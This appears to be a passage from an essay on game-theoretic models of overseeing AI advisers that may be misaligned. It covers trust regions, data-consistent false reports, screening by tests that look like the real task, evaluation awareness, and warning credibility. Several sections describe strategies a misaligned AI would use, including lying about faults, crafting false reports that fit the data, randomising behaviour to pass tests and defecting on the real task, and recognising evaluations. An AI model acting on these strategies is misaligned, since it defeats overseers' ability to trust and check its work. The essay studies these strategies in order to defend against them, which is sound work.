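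An example with 1,000 patients and a 75% chance of alignment shows where the edges come from. An aligned AI accounts for about 270 reports below 36%, and on average 18% of those patients are sick. A misaligned AI does the most damage by reporting a low number whenever the patient is probably sick. This adds 125 low reports, and on average 75% of those patients are sick. Across both groups, 36% of the patients are sick, which is how the doctor interprets a low report. Because 36% is also the correct estimate if the AI behaves in the worst possible way, she doesn't have to commit to her rule in advance. Reports inside the range are safe to believe because a misaligned AI would do less harm with a moderate lie than with an extreme one.

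If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the whole region of believed reports moves up, so the doctor believes higher reports than before and is more sceptical of low ones.

### How likely alignment has to be

With two possible states, advice from a possibly misaligned sender is worthless unless the chance of alignment is above one half. Suppose a program has a fault in one of two files, each equally likely, and the adviser knows which. If the chance of alignment is 40%, a misaligned adviser can name the wrong file five times out of six. The report is then right exactly half the time, so the receiver learns nothing. If the chance of alignment is above 50%, the report is right more than half the time even if a misaligned adviser always lies.

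With ten files, the receiver would find the fault 10% of the time by guessing. If the adviser has only a 20% chance of being aligned, the file it names is the right one at least 20% of the time, whatever a misaligned adviser does. Here, the advice helps whenever the probability of alignment is above 10%. Dworczak and Smolin prove that if extra information always helps the receiver, this threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of states. So an adviser that is probably misaligned can still be useful on a question with many possible answers.

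This doesn't help if the receiver has only two actions and no information of his own. The best rule is then almost always to follow the adviser completely or to ignore it, and the threshold is never below one half. Let G be the expected gain from acting in the cases where the adviser's information favours it, and L the expected loss from acting in the other cases. The receiver should follow the adviser if the chance of alignment is above

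max(L, G) / (L + G)

Suppose an overseer has to approve or reject changes to a program, 5% of which are faulty, and an AI reviewer knows which ones. Approving a sound change gains 1, approving a faulty one loses 100, and rejecting a change is worth 0. Following an aligned reviewer would gain the overseer 0.95 per change on average. A misaligned reviewer could get him to approve only the faulty changes, for an average loss of 5 per change. He should follow the reviewer only if it is at least 84% likely to be aligned, and otherwise reject everything.

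### False reports that fit the data

An overseer can often check a report against some data. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much protection this gives. Their designer decides which patients should get a risky treatment. She knows from past data that the treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, so without further information she treats nobody and gets 0.

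She then gives an AI system access to another attribute, which 40% of patients have, and asks how it relates to the treatment's success. She checks that the answer agrees with the overall success rate of 40%, and treats every group in which the treatment reportedly works for at least half of the patients. Suppose the treatment really works for everyone with the attribute and nobody else.

| Patients, out of 100 | Treatment works for | An aligned AI reports | A misaligned AI reports |
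|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with the attribute | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 without it | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the report is honest, she treats the right 40 patients, for an average payoff of 0.4 per patient in the population. If it is false, she believes that the treatment works for two thirds of the patients without the attribute, so she treats all 60 of them and nobody else, for a payoff of −0.6. Both reports are consistent with her data, which show how many patients will benefit but not which ones. The harm is this large only because the attribute does predict success. If it didn't, the same lie would give her a payoff of −0.12.

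The designer can limit the harm by revealing only attributes that mark rare groups. Suppose the attribute marks 10 patients in 100. A misaligned AI can get those 10 treated wrongly, which gives her a payoff of −0.1. It cannot get the other 90 treated, because it would have to claim that the treatment works for at least 45 of them, and she knows that it works for only 40 patients in all. But an aligned AI can then raise her payoff by at most 0.1. Several even rarer groups would be just as safe if they totalled no more than 10 patients.

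In this example, the protection lasts as long as the attribute marks fewer than 20 patients. If it marks 20, the AI could claim that the treatment works for 40 of the remaining 80, which is enough to get them all treated. Suppose the designer weights the best payoff by the chance of alignment and the worst by the chance of misalignment. She should then reveal the attribute that marks 40 patients when the chance of misalignment is below one third, one that marks just under 20 when it is between one third and one half, and nothing when it is above one half.

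She can do better if she knows something about what an attribute could show. Suppose the treatment works for 30% of patients, and she finds an attribute that might prove the treatment will work for a patient but could never lower the chance of success below 16%. If the attribute marks 16% of patients, Fudenberg and Liang's formulas give her a gain of 0.16 from an aligned AI and a loss of only 0.11 from a misaligned one, so the attribute is worth using when the AI is equally likely to be either. With the best choice of such attributes, she should consult the AI until the chance of misalignment reaches about 71%. But somebody has to establish, without the AI's help, that the chance of success can't fall below 16%.

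### Tests that look like the real task

An overseer could try to find out whether the AI is aligned, instead of limiting the damage a misaligned one can do. A misaligned system that recognises a test will behave well until the real task arrives. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an overseer who makes the tests indistinguishable from the real task and erases the AI's memory after each one. He uses the AI only if it behaves well in every test.

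The AI can't tell whether it is being tested or doing the real task, so it has to behave well with the same probability each time. A misaligned AI that always behaved well would pass, but would then do the real task properly, which in this model it likes even less than not being used. If it always misbehaved, it would never reach the real task. Its best plan is to misbehave some of the time, which gives it a chance of behaving well when tested and misbehaving on the real task.

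Suppose it gains 9 by misbehaving in the real task, loses 1 by doing the task properly, and gets 0 if the overseer doesn't use it. If it behaves well with probability p and there are N tests, its expected payoff is

p^N × [9(1 − p) − p]

which is highest when p = 0.9 × N/(N + 1). With 10 tests, it behaves well 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, it behaves slightly better, 88% of the time, but its chance of passing falls to 0.2%. Chen and colleagues prove that screening becomes almost perfect as the number of tests grows. If a misaligned AI would rather do the task properly than not be used at all, the overseer can get it to behave well every time.

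Erasing the AI's memory of earlier tests matters because the overseer otherwise needs a commitment to make the tests useful. If the AI remembers them, he can still keep it unsure whether it is being tested by drawing the number of tests at random. But the tests then help him only if he commits to using the AI after that number, even if a misaligned AI would certainly misbehave at that point.

The screening result also requires that anything the AI sees in the real task could also appear in a test. Clues that only suggest the task is real don't overturn the result, but they can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Suppose some sign appears in half of real tasks and in 1% of tests, and a misaligned AI misbehaves only when it sees the sign. It would pass all of 10 tests about 90% of the time, and the overseer would need about 300 tests to cut this to 5%. If the sign never appeared in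 tests, no number of tests would be enough. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes this last case, in which a misaligned AI complies in every test and defects once it is sure the task is real.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models read transcripts and judge which were tests. When a test transcript is paired with one from real use, a score based on a model's answers ranks the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. *EvalDetectBench* asks the models directly, so it shows that they have this ability but not whether they use it unprompted. It also doesn't show whether real use contains signs that never occur in tests, which is what the theorem depends on.

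Chen and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to simulate the task and judge how well the AI did it. They doubt this is possible for some of the most valuable work, such as long projects.

### A warning that changes nothing

Alignment alone doesn't make a report useful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot and a human operator who share a goal but fail to prevent an accident the robot foresees.

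The robot proposes to pull an item off a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the rack is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow it. The robot can ask her to review the grasp, which lowers the payoff by 100. But she doesn't treat the request as evidence of danger, so her estimate stays at 30%, and she would stop the grasp only if it were above 34%. When the robot finds a damaged rack, it predicts that asking would lower the payoff without changing her decision, so it goes ahead.

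If both understood that the robot asks only when the rack is damaged, she would stop the grasp when it asked, however unlikely she had thought damage was. The pair would then lose 100 instead of 840. The robot would have no reason to raise a false alarm, because stopping a safe grasp would forfeit the 430. The failure resembles babbling in Sally's first game.

Experience can correct the operator's belief. In Tong's example, 90% of grasps from a damaged rack topple the stack or drop the item, and grasps from a sound rack never do, so after a single accident she knows that the robot's proposals are dangerous. A warning that she ignores can also change her later decisions, if she eventually takes it into account. Tong's preferred remedy is to design the interface so that requests are credible, for instance by keeping them scarce. If the robot also asked before 90% of its safe grasps, a request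 would raise her estimate of damage only from 30% to 32%, and she would be right to let the grasp go ahead.

Doubts about alignment can also make a warning ineffective. Suppose the operator thinks the robot might be misaligned and might ask her to stop the grasp only when the rack is sound. In Dworczak and Smolin's formula, G is 0.7 × 430 = 301 and L is 0.3 × 840 = 252. Leaving aside the cost of asking, she should act on the robot's requests only if it is at least 54% likely to be aligned. Below that, even an aligned robot that clearly sees the damaged rack can't get her to stop the grasp.

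### Where the probability would come from

These models give the receiver different things to rely on.

| Model | What the receiver knows | What the receiver doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Dworczak and Smolin | The chance of alignment, and how informative an honest report would be | What a misaligned adviser would say |
| Fudenberg and Liang | How often the treatment works in each known group, and how common each attribute is | Whether the AI is aligned, and what the attributes show |
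| Chen and colleagues | How to imitate the task and judge the result | Whether the AI is aligned |
| Tong | That the AI shares the goal | What the AI has observed |

Fudenberg and Liang's limit on the harm holds whatever the probability that the system is aligned, but the designer needs an estimate of that probability to decide how large a group to expose. Tests can improve an existing estimate. Suppose an overseer starts out 90% sure that a system is aligned, and an aligned system would always pass his 10 tests. If a misaligned system would pass them only 13% of the time, a pass raises his confidence to about 98.5%. If a misaligned system would recognise the tests and pass every time, he should stay at 90%. In both cases, he needs some other basis for the initial 90%. A record of good work has the same weakness as tests that the system recognises, since a misaligned system may behave well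 while it waits for a more valuable opportunity.

Developers publish assessments of their own systems, but these may not estimate α. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An overseer can't use this judgement as α, because a system that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe might still slant its reports on ordinary tasks. Outside evaluators may be unable to estimate α either. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

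A rough estimate of the chance that an adviser is aligned may be enough when it is far from the threshold for following the advice. An overseer who puts that chance between 60% and 95% can use advice about which of ten files contains a fault, but can't tell whether to follow the reviewer in the earlier example, where the threshold was 84%.

### Whether to assume the worst

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues point out that people sensibly delegate to agents whose interests differ from theirs, such as investment advisers who charge unwelcome fees. They prove that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only to an agent whose values are almost perfectly aligned with hers. But for a particular kind of decision, she can accept considerable misalignment if the agent is accurate enough or has better options than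 she does. They compare expected results, so their approach requires some view of what a misaligned agent would do.

The overseer's view of how a misaligned reviewer would behave can matter more than the chance that the reviewer is aligned. The 84% threshold for the AI reviewer assumes that a misaligned one would recommend every faulty change and reject every sound one. Suppose instead that it recommends one in ten faulty changes and is otherwise honest. Following its advice would then gain 0.95 and lose 0.5 per change on average, so the overseer should follow it even if he is certain that it is misaligned.

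Planning for the worst can also lead to a worse decision when the AI is aligned. Suppose the doctor's own information gives a patient a 5% chance of being sick and an honest AI reports 99%. Together, these imply an 84% chance. But a doctor who is 99% sure that the AI is aligned, and who uses the trust region, arrives at 37% and doesn't order the testing.

The argument for caution is stronger when a few cases matter far more than the rest. If the reviewer lets through one faulty change in ten, but chooses it for the damage it will do, so that it costs 1,000 instead of 100, the average loss is 5 per change again. An overseer who measured only the reviewer's error rate would miss this. It seems reasonable to rely on a system's expected behaviour where the possible losses are similar and limited, and to use worst-case rules where one bad report could do great damage.

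Using one model for many decisions is another reason for caution. If an overseer sends 1,000 changes to a reviewer that is 90% likely to be aligned, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 reviews come from a misaligned system. The average loss is the same as if about 100 dishonest reviews were scattered among honest ones, but an overseer who could recover from 100 bad reviews might not recover from 1,000.
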